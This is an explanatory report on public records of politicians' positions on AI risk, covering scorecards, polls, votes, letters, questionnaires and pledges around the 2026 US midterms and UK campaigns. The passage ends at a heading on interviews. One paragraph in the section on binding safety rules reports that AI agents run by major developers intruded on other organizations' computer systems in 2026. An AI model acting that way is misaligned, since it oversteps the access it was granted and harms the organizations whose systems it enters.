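# Public records of politicians' positions on AI risk and their use to voters

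## What a position record is, and why voters are offered one on AI risk

A position record is a public collection of what politicians or governments have said or done on an issue. Since 2024, campaign groups, journalists and volunteers have published such records on the risks of artificial intelligence. A tracker is a position record that its makers intend to update continuously. A scorecard gives each politician or party a grade, a color or a score. A voter guide is written for a particular election and lists the candidates' positions, or questions voters can ask them. A voting advice application is an online tool that compares users' answers to policy questions with those of parties or candidates.

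The magazine Newsweek, for example, keeps a scorecard on the US Congress. It rated every sitting member from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster") based on votes and public statements (*Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). It also scored members in five categories: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centers. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, instead gives a written profile of each of eight possible candidates for president in 2028.

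### What counts as a position on AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes serious harm. The term is broad, so two narrower ones are useful. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties from a weapon built with AI's help. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Both are usually discussed in connection with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

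A politician can say a great deal about AI without addressing catastrophic risk. Stokel-Walker summarizes four priorities that Vice President JD Vance set out in a speech in Paris in February 2025: keeping the American lead, resisting excessive regulation, preventing ideological censorship by AI systems, and making sure that workers benefit. None of these concerns catastrophic risk. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews ran advertisements about the cost of living against the Republican senator Darlene Graham, calling her "Data Center Darline". Other politicians mean children's schooling or competition with China when they speak of AI. By contrast, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that an advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

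All of these are positions on AI, but a record that listed them in one column would make Andrews and Christiano look like allies on a question that only Christiano had addressed. A record therefore has to name the harm it covers, and its makers have to decide how to treat a politician who has talked at length about a different harm.

### The steps in making a record

In the 2026 Senate race in Michigan, Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, running against Republican Mike Rogers, called for a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Anyone compiling a record of the race would first look for what both candidates had said and done about AI risk, in sources such as speeches, bills, votes and campaign pages. If a candidate had said nothing, the compiler could write and ask, and would then need a way to show a failure or refusal to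 answer.

Next, a coder, who may be a person or a language model, applies a rubric, the written rules for assigning each statement or act to a category or grade. The rubric would have to specify, for instance, whether a ban on superintelligence and a new agency count as one position or two. Candidates change their minds and laws change, so somebody must keep checking the entries and correcting mistakes until election day. The compiler also has to choose how to show the result, perhaps as a table, a matching tool or a chatbot. A voter then still has to come across the record, believe it and care enough to act on it.

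### How AI entered the 2026 campaign

McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, calls AI policy a "total nonfactor" in the presidential election of 2024. Two years later, Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis that Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, cites. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising by money spent, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime, as Hashim and colleagues note. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, while super PACs that favor faster AI development had trouble turning their money into victories, as Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports. (A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.)

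The candidates and their backers were arguing about several different policies, and a politician's view on one is a poor guide to the others.

**Binding safety rules.** California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the Illinois law requires independent safety audits of developers every year. In Congress, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) describes a stronger version now in preparation. It would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses, and let the government pause a model whose developer had failed to deal adequately with a catastrophic risk. Vice President Vance, the most prominent opponent of heavy regulation, argues that strict rules could give China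 the advantage and that big companies could use them to shut out smaller competitors. When leading AI executives asked for government oversight in September 2026, Vance said it felt like a "Trojan horse".

**Preemption** means a federal law overriding state laws, here state laws on AI. In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that contained a ten-year ban on such laws, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. By Trahan's account, the White House then tried to attach the same ban to a defense bill. When that also failed, it told the Justice Department to pursue states that have their own AI protections. The administration again cites competition with China. Trahan replies that California's law has been in force since January 2026 and that many of the world's top AI companies are still there. That answers the fear that companies would leave, though the law has been in force for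 less than a year and could slow companies' work without driving them out. The Senate vote is hard to use in a position record because it doesn't distinguish among the 99 senators who voted the same way.

In 2026, AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organizations' computer systems. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and other industry leaders then called for a more moderate pace, and that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Some want to go further than Amodei. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that voters want a pause on AI itself, and that the way to get one is to target the chips.

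**Data centers** are the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included hard-line stances against them, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Voters also decided 41 local measures, most of them bans, moratoriums or zoning restrictions. Opponents of data centers won all but two, by the count in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), or all but one, by Merchant's and Trahan's counts. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the voters were wrong and that Trump is right about the benefits. It describes him as perhaps the only national politician with anything good to say about data centers.

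### What the polls measured

How much voters appear to care about AI depends heavily on how a pollster asks. Just before the midterm elections, Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,765 US adults, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points for registered voters (Lange, 2026, *Factbox-Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections*). Among registered voters, 42% called limits on building AI data centers very important or the most important issue, and 38% said this about keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports, a prominent issue in American politics. But respondents could call any number of issues very important. When the pollsters asked for the top issue in deciding how to vote, 48% named the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration.

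Far fewer people name AI when a poll asks them to choose a single top issue. In a New York Times/Siena poll of October 2026, which let people answer in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote. The economy came first with 22%. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. Hashim and colleagues, who collected both figures, conclude that AI has a small influence, mainly through other worries such as corruption, jobs and electricity bills.

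The exit polls fit that reading. AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Reason takes the exit polls as proof of a "data center election", but also mentions that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. It attributes this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centers, so that the issue no longer set anyone apart. That is plausible, and if it is right, voters in those races could have learned little from a record of positions on data centers.

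None of this shows that voters were thinking about catastrophe. According to Reason, the main objection to data centers is that they may raise electricity prices. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that concern about AI's effect on the environment has also grown, from 41% of Americans in 2025 to 53% in 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reproduces CNBC figures showing that 40% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home, but only 27% wanted a pause in the development of advanced AI while Congress works on regulations. Nearly 55% wanted companies to continue.

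Across the whole population, unease about the pace of AI is widespread. Hendrix compares several national polls, four of them from the autumn of 2026:

| Poll | Dates and sample | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5; 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace, or too slowly | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28; 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right | 64% too fast |
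| Quinnipiac | September 24–27; 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace, or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18; 2,051 adults | Companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 12% stop, 43% slow down |

Quinnipiac and CBS News asked about nearly the same thing about a week apart and got totals of 77% and 55%, respectively. Quinnipiac's total was probably higher because its question described stopping "until their safety can be evaluated", which sounds temporary and sensible. CBS News offered no such reason. Transformer and PF Global have since published a poll under the headline that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Like the four polls in the table, it measures what people would prefer, not what decides their vote.

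The gap between the two is widest for extinction. The magazine The Argument asked about both in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, so only about 2% did both. Some of the 27% may have answered a strange question offhandedly, and others may believe extinction is likely but see no way for a vote to help prevent it.

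### The case for disclosure, and the doubts

The case for publishing these records is that voters cannot choose on what they do not know. On AI the usual shortcuts work badly. Party is one of them, and in Newsweek's scorecard it predicts a member's stance on data centers: Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. In the other four categories, safety included, the party averages are close together. A voter who wants to know what a member of Congress thinks about AI safety therefore has to look up the individual. (Close averages could also mean that most members think alike, in which case looking them up would not help much.)

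Campaign advertising is no better a guide. The Public First network, which wants stronger safeguards, and its industry-backed rival, Leading the Future, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races through their super PACs. Curi (2026) found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that their advertisements largely avoided AI. Voters in those districts could easily have missed that they were the target of a campaign about AI policy.

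Polls on trust do not show whether voters know where the parties stand. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Someone who has studied both parties' positions and dislikes them would give the same answer as someone who knows nothing about either. Voters do at least say they want information, though saying so takes no effort. *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) reports that 81% of voters call it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

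The most obvious objection to a record on catastrophic risk is that hardly anyone will use it to decide a vote, and the forced-choice polls support that objection. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, responds that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when they are a small fraction of the electorate. Hashim and colleagues add that gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters but can still swing elections. The comparison is partly fair, but those movements took decades to build their voting blocs, and it is not yet clear that AI has one.

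Another doubt is that a grade from 1 to 5 looks like a measurement, which encourages people to read too much into it. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats were AI boosters, and presented this as a defeat for the industry. The figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. It also comes from an election in which, as Reason concedes, the president and the party were unpopular on nearly everything.

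Finally, the people who make records usually have aims of their own. Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for regulation, ran advertisements against candidates of both parties over their positions on AI. The day after the midterms, OpenAI published *2028*, an essay by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026) that lists five questions for anyone thinking of running in 2028. The next president may well regulate OpenAI, so candidates who answer these questions are letting a company with a stake in the election choose the topics.

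## Where politicians' positions can be found

Politicians leave evidence of their views on AI in many places, from formal votes to social media posts. These sources differ in what they show, how easily a reader can check them, and how much political risk they carry. A politician who risks losing donors, allies or votes over a position probably means it.

| Source | What it shows | How to check it | Cost to the politician | How it misleads |
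|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-call vote | A choice on an actual text | Official list of names | High: it is permanent and opponents can use it | One vote may cover a whole package |
| Bill sponsored or cosponsored | A policy the member will put their name to | Official register | Usually low, since few bills advance | A missing name is not opposition |
| Letter to a minister or agency | Agreement with a particular text | Signed copy, usually online | Low | Requests are often mild, and nobody knows who declined |
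| Speech or hearing | Priorities and reasoning | Transcript or video | Low to moderate | Speakers play to the audience in the room |
| Social media post | A stance on a given date | Easy while the post stays online | Very low | Short, and often the work of staff |
| Interview | Reasons, and answers to unwelcome questions | Article or recording | Moderate | Editors and opponents quote fragments |
| Campaign website | What the candidate wants voters to see | Live site or web archive | Low | A topic may be missing for many reasons |
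| Party manifesto | The party's program | Published document | Moderate: voters can hold the party to it | It hides differences within the party |

### Why votes are scarce

Scorecards of legislators usually rest on roll-call votes, in which every member faces the same question on the same day and the legislature publishes how each one voted. There are very few such votes on AI risk. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of bills up to August 3, 2026, lists one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which criminalizes publishing sexually exploitative images without consent. Of the 27 measures listed under civil liberties and consumer protection, 25 had not advanced past introduction. The other two were that law and the DEFIANCE Act, a bill on sexual deepfakes that the Senate passed in January 2026. The House passed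 a package on children's online safety in June. None of these three measures concerns catastrophic risk.

Leaders of the majority party largely decide which bills reach the floor, and they have little reason to schedule a vote that would divide their own members. In September 2026 a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a several-week recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Even when a bill passes, there may be no record of individual votes, since the Senate approves many uncontroversial measures by unanimous consent.

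The Senate's 99 to 1 vote on July 1, 2025 to strike the ban on state AI laws recorded how each senator voted, but the events of that night suggest that support for state regulation was weaker than the count implies. Two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, had agreed on a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years for states that wanted access to half a billion dollars in federal AI infrastructure funding, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed striking the ban altogether. Cruz had championed the ban, yet he also voted to strike it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. A scorecard that relied on this vote would show Cruz and Cantwell as holding the same position.

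Senators also had different reasons for voting the same way. Hendrix's *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (2025) quotes Blackburn's argument that Congress had to pass federal protections for children and online privacy before it could block state AI laws. She was objecting to the timing of preemption and might well support it later. Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Some Republicans feared that their states would lose internet grants (Axios, *Senate strips AI moratorium*, 2025). A senator could hold any of these views without having thought about catastrophic risk.

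The only senator who voted to keep the ban, the Republican Thom Tillis, had just announced that he would not run again, which he said gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes". Other senators may have agreed with Tillis but seen no point in joining the losing side after four in the morning, when the session had already included dozens of votes. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes a report in The Hill that Cruz conceded many senators would rather have avoided the vote.

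### Bills and letters

Members can sponsor a bill or sign a letter without waiting for their leaders, so sponsorships and signed letters are more common than votes. Sponsorship shows which policies a member is willing to be associated with, although a bill may bundle several. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsor the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. According to Steptoe's summary, it would halt construction until Congress had passed laws to review AI products before release, share AI's economic gains with workers, and protect consumers' energy costs and the environment. A cosponsor may care about only one of these.

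A member's bill on one AI harm is weak evidence of their view on another. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, sponsored a bill that would make AI chatbots verify their users' ages, but Newsweek counts him among the AI boosters who lost in November. Someone can want to keep children away from chatbots and still want AI development to go faster.

Sponsoring a bill usually carries little political risk because most bills fail without attracting much attention. Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who ran for the House in 2026, was an exception. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that super PACs that favor AI development targeted him for cosponsoring the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier models. A record could reasonably give more weight to a bill that brought its sponsor powerful opponents.

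Letters can address catastrophic risk more directly than anything that has reached a vote. On May 13, 2026, 35 members of the House, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, about frontier AI (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). The letter concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had used to find thousands of serious software flaws. The members added that general-purpose models might also gain abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear research, and in AI research, before federal agencies had time to adjust. They asked for a process to detect sudden jumps in capability and for plans in case somebody stole a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

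The letter is more informative about these members than the Senate vote is about senators, because it names particular dangers and only 35 of the House's 435 members signed it. But it commits them to very little. They requested a coordination plan, a voluntary framework for giving trusted defenders early access to models, and a briefing, so someone who opposes all binding rules on AI companies could sign it in good conscience. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, one of Newsweek's boosters, signed it alongside Lori Trahan, who wants to let the government pause dangerous models. The other 400 or so members may have refused to sign, hesitated, or never seen the letter.

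Letters from one party are harder to interpret. In August 2026 five Democratic senators pressed the administration about its oversight of frontier models, which a press release from the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (2026) calls "unpredictable". Each of the five may have been worried about the models, eager to criticize President Trump, or both. The same month, House members told Speaker Johnson in a letter that advanced models "pose a clear risk to the safety and security of the American people", and asked for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Their letter is blunter about the danger than the May letter, but it also asks for a discussion rather than a particular law.

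### Hearings, interviews and posts

Politicians' statements can be a better guide to their positions than their votes. Hendrix notes that Cruz discussed the idea of a moratorium on state laws at a Senate committee hearing in May 2025. A compiler would learn more about Cruz's view from the transcript than from the vote seven weeks later. However, hearings also have gaps. The majority party chooses the topics and most of the witnesses, and members who do not sit on the committee normally cannot speak.

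Interviews are especially useful for explaining why a politician has not taken a position. Sanders endorsed Abdul El-Sayed in the Michigan Senate race, but El-Sayed did not take up Sanders's call for a temporary ban on building data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes El-Sayed telling The Washington Post that he did not want to "cede the policymaking space to folks who don't want to impose any limitations". This reason is tactical and consistent with his support for a ban on superintelligence. Without the interview, someone compiling a record of his positions might have attributed his choice to sympathy for the industry.

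An adviser's account of a candidate's views is evidence of them, but the candidate can disown it more easily than a direct quote. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) quotes Luke Bronin, a House candidate in Connecticut, on AI's effects on jobs and children, but relies on a campaign adviser for the views of Evan Turnage, a candidate in Mississippi.

Social media posts take almost no effort to write, but they are numerous and dated, so researchers can use them to follow changes over time. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that The Washington Post analyzed candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026 and found a dramatic change in how they spoke about data centers. According to the newspaper's own summary in *Republicans and Democrats now agree on this issue* (2026), Republicans' public statements turned sharply negative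 within six months. Such a shift might reflect new convictions or just a response to new polls. Either way, a record that relied on a post from 2025 could have misstated a candidate's position by the fall of 2026.

Opponents can use a genuine clip to exaggerate how much two candidates differ. In the race for governor of Wisconsin, the campaign of Republican Tom Tiffany called Democrat David Crowley "Data Center David", citing a 2025 clip in which Crowley supported making the state an "AI and data hub". Many progressives reshared Tiffany's clips and condemned Crowley. According to Semafor's *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers*, the attack obscured how little the two candidates' policies differed. The clip was genuine, so confirming Crowley's words would not have revealed this. Someone compiling the candidates' positions would also have needed Crowley's later statements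 and Tiffany's.

### Campaign websites and manifestos

Nearly every serious candidate has a campaign website, and these sites have no space limit, so they are the easiest place to compare challengers with incumbents. Porter, Case and Treul (2025), in *CampaignView, a database of policy platforms and biographical narratives for congressional candidates*, describe the largest open collection of text from these sites. They and their assistants saved the text in the week before each state's primary and filled gaps from a web archive. The collection covers 5,228 candidates for the House between 2018 and 2022, or 87% of those from the major parties, and contains 43,465 policy statements. Porter and colleagues also cite research showing that the priorities candidates stress in campaigns predict their later priorities in Congress.

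The collection's coders sorted each statement into one of fourteen broad topics, such as healthcare or defense. None of them is technology, so anyone interested in AI has to search the text itself. The collection also comes out too late for voters. The University of Iowa (2026) expects to release the data on the 2026 election in 2027. The Library of Congress also archives the websites and social media of federal candidates. But Porter and colleagues estimate that web archives in general have reliable copies for only about half of primary candidates, so a compiler who waits may find that a page has gone.

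The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that campaigned for AI safety laws, made an early attempt to record what candidates' websites said about AI. In late August 2024, its staff read the sites of the presidential tickets and of Senate candidates in battleground states and open races. They gave a site a red light if it did not mention AI, a yellow light if it mentioned AI without a specific proposal, and a green light if it made at least one specific proposal (Center for AI Policy, *Campaign AI Scorecard*, 2024). Only 4 of the 30 sites contained a clear position, and most did not mention AI (Center for AI Policy, *Stoplight Report*, 2024).

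The test was simple enough for anyone to repeat, and the group stated that it neither approved nor disapproved of the candidates' positions. But a candidate could get a green light without addressing catastrophic risk, for example with a plan to subsidize AI companies or to repeal every rule on them.

In 2026, The Washington Post examined candidates' websites across the country. In 40% of races, at least one candidate listed AI and data centers as an issue, according to Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism*. Gizmodo does not say how many websites were examined. AI appeared more often than Israel, cryptocurrency, manufacturing or racism, and slightly less often than guns. Desjardins and Anderson add in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* that candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI, and that data centers were by far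 the largest part of their proposals.

The increase since 2024 is real, but comparing 4 in 30 with 40% does not measure it, because the two surveys counted different things. The Center for AI Policy counted individual candidates' websites with a specific proposal, in the most prominent contests. The Post counted races, including any in which just one candidate's website qualified. It also counted mentions of data centers, which most voters had not heard much about in 2024.

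The parties' themes differed:

| Theme | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Broad AI harms | 90% | 10% |
| Data centers | 84% | 16% |
| Use of AI by police and the military | 77% | 23% |
| Safety of children | 76% | 24% |
| Jobs | 72% | 28% |
| Broad AI benefits | 70% | 30% |
| China and national security | 24% | 76% |

Gizmodo presents these figures as how often each party's candidates raised a theme, but each pair adds up to 100%, so they are almost certainly each party's share of the mentions of that theme. Democrats account for 70% of the mentions even of AI's benefits, which suggests that they wrote much more about AI overall. The clearest difference in emphasis is on China, the only theme where Republicans lead. Clara Ence Morse, one of the Post reporters behind the analysis, told Desjardins that there is still no fixed party line on AI and that a candidate's ideology does not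 predict their stance.

The label "broad AI harms" could include extinction, but it is too broad to show how many candidates had extinction in mind. Two Democrats who ran for the Senate in Michigan illustrate the range of proposals. Mallory McMorrow's AI plan would ban cellphones in classrooms and stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. El-Sayed published a long list of measures against AI's harms and a separate document on data centers. Both candidates would count equally in a tally of websites that mention AI.

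A detailed page on AI policy used to show at least that someone on the campaign had spent time on the subject. Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026), citing The New York Times, notes that many campaigns use AI to write their websites. The candidate is still responsible for every word, but a compiler can no longer take a detailed page as a sign that the candidate has thought about AI policy.

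In countries where voters mainly choose between parties, they can find many of these positions in party manifestos. *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for* (Tucker, 2024) compared the British parties' manifestos before the general election of July 2024. Labour promised binding regulation of the companies with the most powerful models. The Liberal Democrats and the Greens wanted to regulate AI within European and international frameworks, and the Conservatives stressed both innovation and leadership on global AI safety. Reform UK and Plaid Cymru made no pledge on AI. In 2019, AI had been nearly absent from all the parties' literature.

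One manifesto covers hundreds of candidates, which saves a great deal of work, but voters cannot tell from it whether their own candidate agrees. Manifestos can also appear late. Tucker's first comparison left out the Scottish National Party and the Democratic Unionist Party because they had not published theirs in time.

### What silence means

Under the Center for AI Policy's rules, a senator who had written an AI bill but left it off the campaign site would have received a red light. The red lights therefore could not show that campaigns were "ignoring" Americans' concerns about AI, as the group claimed at the top of its 2024 findings. Many candidates also publish no policies at all. Porter and colleagues found no platform for a quarter of the House candidates they studied, and no website for 12%. Three-quarters of those without a website had raised less than $100,000, so their silence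 about AI probably reflects only the small size of their campaigns.

The sources a compiler checks also affect how many politicians appear to have no position. For *The 2018 Primaries Project*, researchers at the Brookings think tank coded candidates' positions from campaign websites, or from official government sites or campaign Facebook pages if there was no campaign website. They left out Twitter and YouTube. Under a similar procedure today, a candidate who talked about AI every week in videos could end up with a blank entry.

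A politician's silence is more informative when they have had a clear occasion to speak. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) describes likely presidential candidates who avoided taking a side on Sanders's proposal. Because they were prominent and the proposal was public, their silence was probably deliberate, but it does not reveal which side they were on. When Sanders first backed a moratorium on data centers in late 2025, most Democrats asked about it rejected it. By August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum favored state-level pauses. Some of those who stayed silent may have been waiting to see what voters would decide. A questionnaire sent to every candidate removes some of this ambiguity because it gives them all the same occasion to speak.

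### Incumbents and challengers

Incumbents have far more chances to put their positions on record. Only members of Congress can vote on federal bills, sponsor them or question witnesses at congressional hearings. Governors can sign executive orders, as Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania did in 2026 to impose new rules on data centers, which he had generally supported. Some challengers have a record from a lower office, as Bores did from the New York legislature, but many have only a website and a few interviews. In South Carolina, Newsweek could therefore rate Senator Darlene Graham but not Annie Andrews, who defeated her.

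A longer public record can hurt an incumbent. In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott declared that Texas would be the global center for Google's AI data centers, and in August 2026 he paused their construction, as Desjardins and Anderson report. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause an election-time ploy. A challenger with no record on the issue could have taken the same final position without facing that charge.

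A compiler can compare an incumbent and a challenger on the same basis by using only the kinds of sources they share, such as websites and interviews. But this leaves out votes and bills, which are the strongest evidence about the incumbent. Keeping every source and labeling each entry as an act or a promise preserves that evidence, though readers then have to weigh a challenger's untested plan against what an incumbent has done.

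## Asking candidates directly: questionnaires, pledges and silence

Someone compiling a position record can fill a gap by asking the candidate, usually through a questionnaire, a pledge or common statement to sign, or an interview. Answers to a questionnaire are easy to compare because every candidate gets the same questions. A pledge takes less of a candidate's time because someone else has already written the text. An interviewer can follow up on an evasive answer, though the questions differ somewhat from one interview to the next.

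A yes to a broadly worded question may reveal little about what a candidate wants. In 2026, both of the big rival political networks in the US could have answered yes to "Do you support federal regulation of AI?" Public First Action, the advocacy group of the Public First network, presents itself as a supporter of strong federal regulation, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. Its opponent, Leading the Future, says that it supports federal regulation too, as Curi (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. Leading the Future's main aim is to end the patchwork of state laws. A candidate who says yes might therefore want tough requirements for developers, or might mostly want to override state laws. A better question would include the trade-off, such as "Would you vote for a federal law that overrides state safety rules on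 frontier AI without replacing them with comparable rules?"

### Questionnaires

After reading candidates' websites in August 2024, the Center for AI Policy sent an "AI Safety Questionnaire" to campaigns in what it called notable races, as a small pilot project. On October 30 the Center for AI Policy (2024) endorsed two candidates based on their answers: Tom Kean Jr., a Republican member of the House from New Jersey, and Caroline Gleich, who was running for the Senate in Utah. The announcement does not give how many campaigns received the questionnaire or how many replied, so Kean and Gleich may have been the best of many respondents or the only two.

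In his published answer, Kean wanted Congress to help set minimum cybersecurity standards for companies, possibly including mandatory encryption and regular audits, to stop Chinese hackers from stealing intellectual property. The group also praised his support for the AI Labeling Act, which is meant to let people know when content is AI-generated. Gleich said that as a senator she would vigorously oversee AI development by companies and the government, which did not commit her to any particular law. Neither answer addressed catastrophic risk. A voter who saw only that an AI safety group had endorsed both candidates could easily have assumed that they shared the group's main worry.

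In 2026, Public First Action planned a far more ambitious questionnaire for candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general. It covered transparency, child protection, effects on workers, national security risks, whistleblower protections, and the balance between federal and state rules. Axios reported on the questionnaire at its launch, before replies could be counted.

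Of these topics, national security comes closest to catastrophic risk, but it also covers the sale of chips to China. One of the super PACs tied to the group ran advertisements for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to keep advanced chips from foreign adversaries. Candidates also knew that millions of dollars in campaign spending might depend on pleasing one network or the other, so some will have answered with the money in mind.

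### Pledges and common statements

ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has collected signatures from politicians in the United Kingdom since December 2024. The most detailed account is an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and they disclose this conflict of interest. They report that 125 parliamentarians had signed after sixteen months. ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament and had about three people working on this part of the campaign.

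The text that these politicians signed has three parts:

1. Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
2. Specialized AI, such as systems for science and medicine, is beneficial, but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.
3. The UK can get the benefits and limit the risks by keeping its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

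The first part is a factual report of what others have said, so someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction can sign it truthfully, though most readers will take a signature as agreement. The third part doesn't specify what the regulation would contain, so politicians who want to ban superintelligence can sign, as can those who would be satisfied with mandatory safety tests. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation, so a Labour member who signs is partly asking the party to keep that promise. All this helps explain why politicians from several parties signed the statement.

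The second part commits a politician to more, because signatories endorse a claim few politicians make in public, that superintelligent AI would endanger national security. lgonza and the co-author rate the demand on signatories as "high". That seems right for the sentence about superintelligence but too high for the one about regulation.

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, compared with the 125 politicians who backed the broader text. Those numbers overstate the difference in support, because the 125 included members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures, who could not sponsor an amendment in the Commons. Some MPs who would have sponsored it may also never have heard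 from Sobel. Even so, a voter learns more from an MP's sponsorship of the amendment than from support for the broader text, because the amendment specifies a power, who would hold it and when that person could use it.

Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster. The Westminster group is split almost equally between the Commons and the unelected House of Lords, so voters can reward or punish fewer than 80 of the 125.

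Most of the politicians who have not signed have probably never met anyone from ControlAI. The campaign held just over 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians it met who had not already supported it signed afterwards. The others chose not to sign after a briefing on extinction risk, which is evidence of doubt, but the list of signatures, like letters in Congress, does not distinguish them from the hundreds who were never briefed. Politicians who agree to a meeting are also likely to be more sympathetic than their colleagues, so the 48.5% is a poor guide to Parliament as a whole.

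Campaigners can also threaten to penalize candidates who refuse. On October 7, 2026, less than four weeks before the midterms, the group Guardrails Action published a letter warning American politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Gold's report came out the same morning, too early to count commitments.

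The same day, the super PAC Guardrails Alliance announced it would spend $1.2 million against three House candidates, Republicans Aaron Flint and Jay Feely and Democrat Jimmy Gomez. Curi notes that all three had support from Leading the Future. Guardrails Alliance chose them because of their backers, so its choice does not show how any of them would have answered the letter.

Threatening to advertise against candidates who don't sign a pledge probably produces more commitments, and opponents can use a broken public commitment against a politician. But a candidate who signs to avoid the advertisements reveals little about their beliefs. This may not matter much to voters if the candidate keeps the promise after the election, when the campaigners' attention has moved elsewhere.

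### Reporters' questions and interviews

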